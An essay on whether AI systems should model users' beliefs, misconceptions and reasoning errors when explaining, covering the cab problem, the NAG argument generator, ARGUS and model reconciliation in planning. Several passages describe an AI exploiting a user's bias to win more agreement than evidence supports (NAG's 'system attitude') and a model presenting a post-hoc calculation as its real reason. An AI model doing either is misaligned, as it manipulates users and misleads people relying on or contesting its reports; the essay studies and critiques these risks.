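# Should AI systems model a user's beliefs, confusion and irrationality in order to explain their reasons?

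## What a user model is and what an explanation is for

A user model is a computer system's representation of the person it is addressing, including what she knows, what she has wrong, how she tends to reason and perhaps how she feels. Computer scientists have worked on such models since at least the 1980s, for dialogue systems, tutoring programs and more recently chatbots. The models are usually used for tailoring, which means changing the content, order or wording of a message to suit its reader. There is some dispute about how much of the person a system should model when it explains its own reasons. A model of her mistakes could help the system teach her something, but it could also help the system get her agreement without teaching her anything.

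### The cab problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a puzzle in the early 1970s that is a good test case. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests him in similar light and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

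Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining new evidence with what one knew beforehand, gives the answer:

P(blue, given that he says "blue") = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. If 100 cabs pass the witness, 15 are blue, and he correctly calls 12 of them blue. The other 85 are green, and he wrongly calls 17 of them blue. So 12 of his 29 reports of "blue" are right, or about 41%. This is well below the witness's 80% accuracy because only 15% of all cabs are blue, a figure called the base rate.

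In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave the problem, with the colours swapped, to students and university applicants. The most common answer and the median were both 80%, but only 36% of participants gave that answer, and about 10% gave one near 41%. Korb, McConachy and Zukerman therefore slightly overstate the pattern in *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation* when they say that most people answer 0.80. In some variants of the problem, up to 70% of people repeated the witness's figure, but on the basic version, a system that expected everyone to answer 80% would be wrong about nearly two people in three.

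### Why one person says 80%

Take one juror who does say 80%. There are at least four reasons why she might, and each calls for a different explanation.

The juror may never have learned that base rates matter. Bar-Hillel describes an experiment by Hammerton (1973) in which people got a similar problem without the base rate and showed no sign of noticing the omission. A juror like that needs a short lesson, and the count of 100 cabs would probably do. But ignorance can't fully explain the error, because people do use base rates when they have nothing else to go on, and Bar-Hillel notes that even trained statisticians slip when they rely on intuition instead of calculating.

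A different juror knows about base rates but has misread what "80% reliable" means. She needs to know how often the cab is blue when the witness says "blue", but the court measured how often he says "blue" when the cab is blue. Confusing the two is common enough to have several names. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* lists four, including "inverse fallacy". The argument behind it, which Bar-Hillel calls seductive, is that the witness's identifications are right 80% of the time, so this one has an 80% chance of being right. But the 80% is an average over both colours. In this city he is right about 96% of the times he says "green" (68 out of 71) and 41% of the times he says "blue".

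The puzzle's wording makes this mistake easy to make. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* gives a fuller version in which the court tests the witness on a sample of cabs, half of them blue and half green. In that sample, a report of "blue" is right 80% of the time. So this juror's answer is correct for the court's test, but she has applied it to a city where a much smaller share of cabs are blue. Telling her that base rates are important would probably not address her mistake, and it would help her more to compare the test sample with the city's cabs.

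Another juror knows all of this and still habitually passes over dull statistics. Nisbett and colleagues proposed in the 1970s that people ignore base rates because such figures are pallid and abstract, while a witness is vivid. Bar-Hillel attributes the neglect to perceived relevance. In her account, people rank their information by how relevant it seems and rely only on the top item. In one of her problems, two motors drive a pump, one motor has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a fallible device indicates that the other is at fault this time. The arithmetic is identical to the cab problem, yet the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. Across the five stories she built on this pattern, the median ranged from 38% to 75%, so the effect seems real but uneven.

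The obvious way to help this juror is to present the statistic as a cause, but an honest explainer can do that only if the causal version is true. Korb and colleagues report that people stop ignoring the 85% when they are told that green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. Green cabs could make up 85% of the fleet without causing that share of the accidents.

Finally, the juror may feel tested and answer fast. In the three experiments in *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection*, maths-anxious students did worse on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, even after the researchers allowed for maths knowledge or achievement. In the third experiment, anxious students also rushed and were less confident. None of the experiments used the cab problem. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, timed 158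 students on short trick puzzles and on probability questions. Response times on the trick puzzles fitted a clash between fast intuition and slow deliberation, but the evidence was mixed on the probability questions, including those about base rates. Typical answers took half a minute or more, so even the wrong ones presumably involved some thought. Haste looks like the least well supported of the four accounts. Where it is the right one, the juror needs time and some sign that nobody is grading her, but no new content.

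All four jurors give the same number, so a system can't tell from the number alone which of them it is addressing. A person also may not reason like the same juror from one question to the next. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave people a cab problem with base rates of 25% and 75%, where the right answer is 57%, and the same problem recast as balls drawn from urns. Many people answered the urn version with the base rate, and the witness's 80% was a much more common answer in the cab version. Much of that shift came from individuals switching from one figure to the other. "She ignores base rates" may therefore be true of a person only under a particular wording, so a system that stores it as a fact about her could be wrong when the wording changes.

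### The layers of a user model

A different part of a user model would describe each of the four jurors. Knowledge covers the facts and concepts a person has or lacks. A misconception is a stable false belief or faulty procedure that yields predictable mistakes, like reading "80% reliable" backwards. An error model predicts how someone's reasoning departs from a correct standard, even when she knows better. Emotion covers states like feeling tested. *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1988) divides the contents of user models differently, into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. This scheme includes the person's goals, which matter a great deal in practice but which the cab problem holds fixed.

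A person is confused when they notice that their beliefs conflict or that they can't follow something. The juror who misreads the 80% has a misconception but is not confused. She may well become confused when the system gives her the figure of 41%.

An error model also needs a normative model to measure errors against. The normative model is the system's own best account of what the evidence supports, and it can be wrong. The 41% figure, for example, assumes that the city-wide share of blue cabs holds on the street where the accident happened. Bar-Hillel grants that it would be legitimate to use the share in that part of town instead, if one knew it. A juror who passes the corner every night and sees as many blue cabs as green ones is right to say 80%. A system that attributes her answer to base-rate neglect misdiagnoses her and discards the best available evidence.

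User models can be explicit or implicit. Korb and colleagues built an explicit one into a program called NAG (Nice Argument Generator), alongside its normative model. The user model represents the base-rate fallacy as a curve that converts the frequencies a person knows about into the flatter probabilities she is likely to reason with. Anyone can print that curve and dispute it. A chatbot may keep no such record but still answer a hesitant, misspelt question in simpler words than it would use for an expert. Whatever inside the system produces that difference is an implicit user model. Some researchers in the 1980s reserved the term "user model" for the explicit kind. The distinction still matters to users, who can inspect and correct an explicit model if the designers let them but can only guess at an implicit one.

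In people, the corresponding ability goes by the name theory of mind: attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and using them to predict or explain what they do. The classic check is the Sally-Anne test. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, after which Anne moves the marble to a box. Asked where Sally will look, a child who can represent a false belief says the basket. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI systems need something similar in order to explain themselves, and they point out that a physician explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague. On their account a system needs an approximation of the person's own task and goals, and also of what she believes the system's task and goals to be. (Planning theory of mind goes a step further and uses a causal picture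 of someone's mental states to plan what to ask and say in order to change them.)

### Four things an explanation can be for

Someone who explains 41% to the juror might want any of four results. The first is understanding, which means she can say why the answer is 41% and work out what happens if the numbers change. The second is acceptance, which means she adopts 41% as her answer. The third is well-judged reliance, which means she follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, for instance when it applies the city's cab figures to a street where they don't hold. The fourth is lasting learning, which shows only later, when she reads a positive test result for a rare disease and asks, unprompted, how rare the disease is.

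Which of these counts as success depends partly on the audience. *Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025), a review of research on explainable AI, notes that developers use explanations to debug models, policymakers to judge accountability, and end users to decide how to use a system. It also separates explaining how an AI system works from explaining why it merits use. The second is close to seeking acceptance, and the review acknowledges that an explanation can gain acceptance through the credibility of its source or an appeal to emotion as well as through logic.

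An explanation can lead someone to accept an answer without helping her understand it at all. Suppose the system tells the juror that night-time witnesses are less reliable than they sound, and that statisticians who worked through this case put the figure at 41%. Both statements could be true, and she might well accept the number. But she has learned that night-time witnesses are unreliable, so if the witness had said "green" instead, she would discount his testimony again and put the figure at perhaps 60%, when the right answer is 96%.

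Bordalo and colleagues ran a similar experiment. In one version of their cab problem, they kept the statistics the same but said the court had found the witness "very unreliable", since he identified each colour correctly "only about 80% of the time", and stressed that the large majority of cabs were blue. Fewer people then made the error of answering with the witness's 80%, but more made the opposite error of answering with the base rate alone.

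Someone can also understand an explanation perfectly well and disagree with it. A juror might follow every step to 41% and still refuse to act on it because she thinks the size of a company's fleet is no evidence about what one of its drivers did. Courts often exclude base-rate evidence as irrelevant. Bar-Hillel thinks some of their objections clearly commit the base-rate fallacy, but she concedes that others reflect sound reasoning.

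### Reporting reasons and justifying a conclusion

The explanations so far have all been about the cab. When an AI system explains itself, it could be reporting what led it to its output or offering good grounds for believing that output. The cab problem has been around for half a century, so it may appear many times in a language model's training text. The model could produce "41%" from memory and then print the Bayes calculation underneath. The calculation would fully justify the answer, but it would be a false report of how the model reached it.

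Whether an explanation gives the system's real reason hardly matters to a student who wants to learn Bayes' theorem, but it matters a lot to someone deciding how far to rely on the system. If the base rates change to the 25% and 75% that Bordalo and colleagues used, a system that calculates its answer will move to 57%, while one that recalls it may stay at 41% and justify it just as fluently. The real reason also matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. Sreedharan and colleagues read European data protection law as giving people a right to contestable explanations of automated decisions, such as loan refusals. An applicant who gets a plausible justification instead of the real reason will contest the wrong thing.

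Tailoring is riskier for reports than for justifications. A system can choose the order and wording of its actual reasons and still be reporting them. If it adds a reason because the listener will find it convincing, it is no longer reporting, and if it presents that reason as its own, it is misleading her. It may also be manipulating her, in the sense of bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in her reasoning, but people dispute how to define manipulation.

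### Three positions

Sparck Jones (1989) began to question the general presumption that interactive systems should tailor their output to the user. There are now roughly three positions on how much a system needs to model about the juror. Korb and colleagues represent the most demanding position, that the system needs a model of how she misreasons, because a correct argument may fail to persuade someone who neglects base rates. Sreedharan and colleagues are closer to the view that the system needs to model only what she knows and misunderstands, so that it can supply what she is missing or correct what she has wrong. The least demanding position is that the system needs no model beyond the conversation itself, and should give its reasons plainly and let her ask about whatever she doesn't follow.

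## The case for modelling how people misreason

A hearer can accept every premise of a sound argument and still end up with the wrong belief because she gives one premise too much weight and another too little. Korb and colleagues therefore think that arguing well requires knowing how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion and predicting how the argument will affect the particular audience. They call an argument "nice" if it is both close enough to correct and likely to persuade.

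Persuasion, as Zukerman, McConachy and Korb (1998) use the term, doesn't have to be salesmanship, because the goal isn't always to make belief as strong as possible. Their program NAG aims for a range of belief, which can be modest. *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* gives 0.5 to 0.6 as an example and mentions inducing doubt, for which strong belief would be inappropriate, as one possible goal.

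A model of how a listener misreasons is as useful to an honest speaker as to a dishonest one. Suppose the evidence makes something 70% likely, and the listener habitually overestimates the chances of likely things. Even if the speaker gives each piece of evidence its proper weight, the listener may come away thinking it is 90% likely. A speaker who models only what she knows won't predict this, because he assumes that she correctly combines what she knows.

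The error model also helps when the user presents an argument first. People usually leave premises out of their arguments, so NAG starts by trying to supply the missing steps. If it can't find a version that is acceptable in both its normative model and its user model, it picks a proposition that the two models rate differently and builds a counterargument on that. For the juror who neglects base rates, the two models would differ on how likely a blue cab was before the witness spoke, so a counterargument could start there without disputing the witness's eyesight.

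### How NAG builds an argument

Korb, McConachy and Zukerman built NAG at Monash University in the second half of the 1990s. Its normative model and its user model each contain a Bayesian network, a map of propositions joined by links that record how far belief in one proposition should change belief in another. The two networks can differ on the facts and on how strongly one fact supports another.

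In one test scenario, NAG has to argue that a large, iridium-rich asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. It starts from a short preamble, which says that the dinosaurs died out around then and that giant sequoias spread in California. It then goes through a loop:

1. It marks the propositions that the preamble and the goal mention as active. Activation spreads from these to neighbouring items and fades as it goes. Whatever ends up above a threshold enters the argument.
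2. It searches its databases and rule collections for anything else that bears on those propositions.
3. It calculates how strongly the argument supports the asteroid, once in the normative network and once in the user's.
4. If both results fall within their target ranges, it trims the argument and presents it. Otherwise it adds the newly connected propositions to the context and goes round again.

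In the first round, the user accepted only one usable premise, about iridium deposits, and the argument was too weak in both networks. In the second round, the argument connected the dinosaurs and the sequoias to the asteroid through a sudden cooling of the climate, which made it strong enough.

The first step is to simulate attention, because recalculating a large network takes too long for a conversation and a person can't take in everything relevant either. In trials by Zukerman and colleagues, this shortcut reduced the average time for a finance argument from about 131 seconds to 33, and it changed the argument in only one run across all five test scenarios. The simulation limits attention in the normative model too, so a user can change the model's assessment just by mentioning something it already contained.

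The trimming step removes propositions as long as belief stays within both ranges. In the asteroid argument, it removed the discovery of a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico because the argument worked without it. A reader who wanted to understand the case for an asteroid would probably want to know about the crater. But NAG measures success by the belief she ends up with, so a fact that only improves her understanding is unnecessary by that measure.

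Having two networks matters most when their results differ. *A Bayesian Approach to Automating Argumentation* (McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, 1998) describes a run in which NAG argued that there was a copper deposit at a site in Arizona. The user model treated some inferences as very strong, so the argument reached its target in that model while still falling short in the normative one. NAG then found further support for a premise about erosion, and the argument reached its target in both. A program with only a user model would have stopped earlier, with an argument that persuaded the user on too little evidence.

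Sometimes no argument passes both tests. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System* (Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, 1999) describes a later version that then tries adding premises that only the normative model supports. If that fails too, the system tries to argue for the opposite conclusion.

### The three modelled errors

NAG's user model covers three errors. Belief bias is the tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes and weaker when it doesn't. Overconfidence here means exaggerating the probability of likely events and the improbability of unlikely ones. NAG models it with an S-shaped curve that converts a frequency the user knows into the belief she probably starts from, so a very low frequency becomes an even lower belief. Base-rate neglect has its own, flatter curve, which pushes the predicted answer to the cab problem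 towards 80%.

The errors enter the calculation as multipliers. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a piece of evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Correct reasoning multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. For each piece of evidence in the user model, McConachy and colleagues multiply by three further factors:

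new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × belief-bias factor × overconfidence factor × base-rate factor

If an error is switched off for a given inference, its factor is 1 and has no effect. With all three errors switched off, the simulated user reasons correctly from her own beliefs, and the model covers only her knowledge and misconceptions. Anyone who models only those is therefore assuming that all three factors are 1. This makes the more modest position a special case of the demanding one, which is a point in the demanding position's favour.

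The belief-bias factor depends on what the user already thinks. It is 1 when her prior belief is 0.5, rises above 1 for evidence that supports a strong belief, and falls well below 1 for evidence that supports something she firmly disbelieves. As a result, NAG tends to predict that people will need more and better arguments than they should to change their strongly held beliefs.

### Dr A, Dr C and the system attitude

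Korb and colleagues illustrate this with a university hiring committee and two fictitious applicants. Professor H has known one applicant, Dr A, for several years and thinks well of her. She has good qualifications and has already published, but her interview goes badly. In the normative model, her qualifications, publications and interview give a probability of 0.7 that she will publish often in future.

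Professor H, however, starts from a belief of 0.8, and the user model for him includes belief bias. The weights on the two facts in her favour rise from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.65. The weight on the interview shrinks from −0.1 to −0.02, so the interview barely changes his belief. He ends at 0.9.

Suppose NAG's task is to convince him that Dr A is highly likely to publish often. Its argument depends on a user profile, which lists the errors the person is prone to, and a parameter called the system attitude, which sets how far NAG may exploit them. If the system attitude permits, NAG can rely on the professor's bias and present just those three facts. Otherwise, it has to build a longer argument with more evidence, because three facts are too weak to justify such a strong belief. It would have to do the same for someone with no prior impression of Dr A.

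Exploiting the bias makes the argument shorter, but it leaves the professor at 0.9 on evidence that the program rates at 0.7. Some of that gap may not be error, because he has known Dr A for years and his 0.8 could reflect things he has seen that the normative model leaves out. Still, the example shows how directly an error model can be used to get more agreement than the evidence justifies. Whether a system may ever do this is a moral question, and in NAG, whoever sets the parameter decides it. McConachy and colleagues report their own results for a "normal" attitude, which allows a small departure from what is correct.

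Dr C's case is the opposite. Professor J has never heard of him, sees that Dr C did his doctorate and later research at a university with a weak reputation, and rejects the application without reading further. NAG has to raise Professor J's degree of belief that Dr C will publish often to 0.7. If the user model represents Professor J as free of overconfidence, NAG concedes that the institutions are weak but cites Dr C's publications and excellent references. If the model represents him as overconfident, he starts out more dismissive, and NAG also cites Dr C's high measured ability and a book contract.

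Here the error model compensates for a weakness instead of exploiting it, and nothing in the longer argument looks objectionable. But an explainer with no error model could have got the same result by giving everybody all four facts. In this example, the error model only lets the explainer leave out two of them for a level-headed reader. That saves little reading for someone with one application to consider, though it would save more if there were forty facts to choose from.

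### When supporting evidence counts against a claim

The multipliers also have a mathematical flaw. Suppose a committee member gives Dr A only a 20% chance of publishing often (odds of 0.25), then learns that she has already published. If such a record is four times as common among people who go on to publish often as among those who don't, the likelihood ratio is 4. The table shows his resulting belief under different belief-bias factors. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from NAG.

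| Belief-bias factor | Ratio × factor | New odds | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no bias) | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9% |

With a factor of 0.5, his belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, as it should in a model of belief bias. At 0.25, he ignores the evidence. At 0.1, learning that Dr A has published makes him think she is less likely to publish. Evidence moves him the wrong way whenever the factor is smaller than 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, so this happens most easily with weak evidence. With a ratio of 1.5, any factor below about 0.67 has this effect.

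Korb and colleagues say a low factor suppresses the impact of evidence, so they probably didn't intend the reversal. Their Dr A example avoids it because NAG applies the factors there to link weights, and a positive factor can shrink a weight but can't change its sign. Raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1 would prevent the reversal equally well. With a power of one half, the ratio of 4 becomes 2 and the committee member ends at 33%. Even with a power close to 0, he wouldn't drop below his starting 20%.

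For a time, though, the reversal looked like a real feature of human reasoning. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. This became known as the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested for it in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 political issues, and they reused the original item about Iraq. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side.

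The experiments make a belief-bias factor of 0.1 a poor default. A system that used it would predict that a true and relevant fact would do harm, and might leave that fact out for a user who would very probably have accepted it. The experiments don't count against milder belief bias, since a person can move in the right direction but too little. They also don't prove that backfire never happens. The blog Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that the materials concerned American politics, and that other attitudes or countries might give different results.

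### The evidence from NAG's users

Korb and colleagues did not test any arguments on users in 1997, and they call their evidence "indicative only". They describe their treatment of reasoning errors as "simple and probably naive", and note that these errors depend on the situation, much as answers to the cab problem change with its wording. NAG's curves don't account for this. In 1998, the switches that turn each error on or off were still only tags in the user model, and setting them according to a person's expertise or alertness was future work.

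The psychologist Jonathan Evans, whom Korb and colleagues cite, argued that most of these errors come from failing to notice some relevant feature of the problem. If he is right, a multiplier describes the result of the error but not its cause. Professor J went wrong because he stopped reading. A system that modelled this could ask him to look at the publication list, which might work better than an argument calibrated to his overconfidence. Korb and colleagues accept that attention and bias are probably linked, but NAG models them separately.

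In the first test on users, in 1998, Zukerman and colleagues put the asteroid argument on the web and got 32 respondents. They asked for people's beliefs before and after, and looked at those who had started with no opinion or a wrong one. Of these, 58% moved to the correct belief about the asteroid and 36% did so about the sudden cooling. On two background facts about iridium, the shares were 83% and 92.5%. Only the largest shift, on the abundance of iridium in asteroids, was statistically significant. NAG had taken that fact from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and persuading people of it hardly requires a theory of human irrationality.

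The 1999 evaluation used a fictional murder so that nobody would have prior opinions about it. Sixteen current and former members of the Monash department read the facts and then NAG's argument that the suspect, Itchy, was innocent. They could then question the argument by removing a premise, asking for more support for another, or asking what would follow if some claim were less certain. The mean belief in Itchy's guilt was 41% after the initial argument and 36% after the questioning, but the difference was not significant. Participants' confidence in their own judgments fell after the initial argument and rose overall after the questioning. Zukerman and colleagues suggest that confidence may have fallen because NAG's argument contradicted people's intuitions.

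Neither study compared arguments built with the error factors against arguments built without them. The web study tailored its arguments to what people already believed, so a respondent who accepted the sudden cooling didn't have to read the case for it. The 1999 study tested the effect of letting people question an argument. The evidence from NAG's users therefore neither supports nor contradicts Korb and colleagues' central claim that predicting someone's errors leads to better arguments for that person.

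### Audience models without the errors

Later researchers often modelled the audience but left out its reasoning errors. In *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) represented a person by her stances on up to 48 controversial issues, such as abortion and the death penalty, taken from user profiles on a debating website. Their software collected 25 words typical of each side of an issue. They further trained a language model, GPT-2, on about 400,000 arguments, then steered it towards the words that matched the person's stances. For someone who favours environmental protection, for instance, the steered model described whaling as harmful to the environment, while the unsteered model called it a sport.

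Matching claims to people's beliefs didn't work very reliably. Annotators read each claim and guessed the stance of the person it was meant to match. They guessed correctly for 37% of claims made with the automatic word lists, and for 45% after the researchers removed unsuitable words by hand. For claims from a model that knew nothing about the person, they were right 44% of the time. The task was probably too hard to tell the methods apart, since annotators were right for only 42% of the claims that users had written themselves. The researchers didn't test whether matching a claim to someone's beliefs makes it more convincing to that person.

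*ARGUS* (Hu, August 2026) takes a far more ambitious approach, using current language models to write a persuasive article for or against a given proposition. Before the article is planned, a language model describes the audience in two parts. The first lists emotional triggers and up to five claims the audience would make, each with the belief or feeling behind it. The second lists the audience's values and ways to reconcile the article's position with them. A planning step then divides the article into subtopics, assigns each one mainly to logic, emotion, credibility or evidence, and anticipates an objection to it.

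In one example, ARGUS has to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. According to the audience description, sceptics will dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase. So the article first defines the term as software that detects danger and reduces harm, then introduces automatic braking and other testable features. This tailoring is sensible and requires only a guess about what people believe. The description doesn't cover reasoning errors such as base-rate neglect, although the instructions for the planning step mention the audience's "biases".

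ARGUS also differs from NAG in whom it models. Its language model infers the audience from the proposition and the opposing stance, so on short propositions it describes a typical opponent. It gets closer to an individual on posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people set out an opinion at length and invite others to refute it. ARGUS also has no counterpart to NAG's normative model. It checks its claims for factual accuracy, but it argues for whichever side the user assigns, even one that contradicts the empirical consensus. NAG could have switched sides in that case, whereas Hu reports that ARGUS fails most sharply there.

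Most of the testing involved no people. Hu compared ARGUS with four simpler methods on three language models, using 30 inputs from each of three collections. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then compared the articles in pairs, and ARGUS ranked first in all nine combinations of collection and model. Hu also had GPT-5.4 take the role of a sceptical reader and rate from 1 to 10 how far each article changed that reader's view. ARGUS averaged between 6.5 and 7.9 depending on the underlying model, 0.2 to 0.7 points ahead of the best of the other methods.

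One reason to discount these results is that ARGUS revises its drafts against a checklist of persuasiveness, coherence, accuracy, appeal to values and rhetorical balance, and the judge scores articles on nearly the same checklist. When Hu removed one component at a time, removing the revision step lowered the score most and removing the audience description lowered it least. The planner also tends to use appeals to emotion and credibility for resistant audiences, but on the ChangeMyView posts, articles with more emotional appeal scored lower with the simulated sceptic. That is only a correlation, and the planner may have used more emotion on the hardest cases.

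In the only test with people, three college students in computing and data science ranked five anonymous articles by persuasiveness for each of 30 propositions, and ARGUS had the best average rank. Their agreement was low, at 0.242 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They judged persuasiveness in general, whether or not they belonged to the audience ARGUS was targeting, and nobody measured their beliefs before or after reading. They also saw no articles from a version of ARGUS without the audience description, so their preference could just as well reflect the planning or the revision. Hu concedes that the description is plausible but unverified, and leaves it to future work to check whether the simulated changes of mind match those of real readers.

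## The case for modelling only what people know and misunderstand

ARGUS's description of its audience is mostly a list of beliefs. Some researchers think that beliefs are all an explainer needs to model. They argue that when a sensible person finds a decision baffling, she usually has different beliefs about the situation, and that correcting them will either satisfy her or reveal a real disagreement. This argument doesn't require everyone to reason perfectly.

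*Finding Uncommon Ground*, by Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that helps someone bake a birthday cake and then puts it on the patio table. She asks why. The robot could truthfully answer that the cake has to stay cool, but she already knows that and wants to know why it isn't in the fridge. She may not realise that it's too big to fit, or that the patio is now colder than the house. Or she may know both and think that a patio is the wrong place for a cake, in which case she will want to correct the robot. Each possibility calls for a different reply, and she isn't reasoning badly in any of them. The paper calls the beliefs that the robot and the user don't share "uncommon ground", and proposes that the robot use its record of past conversations to estimate which of its reasons are new to her.

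A guess about someone's beliefs is also easier to check than a guess about her biases. The robot can ask whether she knew how cold it was outside. She could answer that, but she probably couldn't say how much weight she gives to base rates.

### Model reconciliation

The most precise version of this position comes from automated planning, where a program searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Earlier planners explained their plans in terms of their own models. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) compare this to a soliloquy. They propose model reconciliation instead, in which the planner finds the differences between its model and the listener's that make the plan look wrong, and corrects them.

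A planning model contains a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and effects. Two models matter here. M_R is the model that the robot plans with, and M_H is what the human takes M_R to be. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan that works in M. A plan that doesn't work in M has infinite cost there. The human needs an explanation when

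C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

The robot's plan is then the best one available in its own model, while the human can see a cheaper one in hers. An explanation E is a set of updates to her model. Each update adds something that M_R contains and M_H lacks, or removes something that M_H contains and M_R doesn't. The explanation is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Once she has a complete explanation, her own model contains no better plan, so she can't think of one. Every update to her model has to agree with M_R. Otherwise, the same search could produce false explanations that satisfy her just as well.

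The simplest complete explanation lists every difference between the two models, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch. It always works, but it can be long and mostly irrelevant. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It can still include irrelevant facts and leave out the one that matters. Suppose the robot takes the stairs because the lift is broken, and the human thinks the lift works. The lift isn't part of the robot's plan, so a plan patch won't include the fact that it's broken.

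A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. To find one, the program tries each correction on its own, then combinations of two, and so on, until one works.

### The robot that has to crouch

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a torso that moves up and down. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so Fetch doesn't need a separate crouch.

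Suppose the robot Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The human doesn't know three facts: that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a crouch, and that tucking lowers the torso. So she can't see why the robot tucks its arm. The paper's example has no action costs, so the ones here are invented: 2 for picking up the block, 1 for tucking, 1 for crouching, 4 for moving and 2 for putting the block down.

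| What she learns | Cheapest plan in her model | Its cost | Cost of the robot's plan in her model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | 8 | 9 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 9 | 9 |
| Moving requires a crouch | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 9 | Infinite |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a crouch | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 10 | Infinite |
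| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 9 | 9 |
| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 9 | 9 |

It's enough to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm, so that is the minimally complete explanation. The model patch contains all three facts. So does the plan patch, because all three concern tucking or moving.

The table also shows that learning another true fact can make a good explanation fail. If she knows that moving requires a tucked arm and then learns that it also requires a crouch, the robot's plan looks impossible to her, because she thinks the robot is still upright when it sets off. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define the minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that still works whatever else she learns about the robot's model. Here it consists of two facts: moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking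 lowers the torso. Their own version replaces the first fact with the requirement to crouch. That also works with these action costs, but it would fail if crouching had a lower cost than tucking.

The shortest explanation gets the human to agree with this plan, but she still doesn't know that Fetch has to crouch. If she later raises its torso to get a better view and drives off, it could fall over. NAG had a similar weakness when it dropped the crater from its asteroid argument. Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out by pointing out that schools teach Newton before Einstein. That's reasonable if someone only has to approve a plan, but less so if she has to operate the robot.

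How much a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated humans by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's model. In four problems about a planetary rover, the simulated human's model differed from the planner's in ten places, and one or two corrections were enough. In four delivery problems with five differences, the minimal explanation needed four or five corrections, so it left out at most one. The search for a minimal explanation also slows down as the number of differences grows. On four problems about stacking blocks, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten.

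### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, reported the first user studies. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has the map from before the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths, so the robot's routes can look strange to the commander.

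In the first study, 22 people took the robot's part, and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that the route was possible and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally work out explanations of this kind.

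It's weak evidence for that, because the instructions asked for minimal corrections and the materials encouraged people to correct maps. The participants' doubts are more informative. Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many wrote extra notes. Some notes compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives, which a teammate with a perfect map and perfect planning ability wouldn't need.

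In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw a route and judged whether it was the best one or merely a possible one. They could ask for an explanation, given as corrections to their map. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation. They could also skip a map without losing points. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although no route was impossible. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 for a high score.

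People who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly" able to judge the route correctly, and most said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. So people can use corrections to their picture of a situation, at least when the picture is a map. But no group judged the same routes without access to explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues also don't claim that minimal corrections led to better judgments than complete lists of differences. If the two worked equally well, knowing what the commander already believed shortened the explanation but didn't make it clearer.

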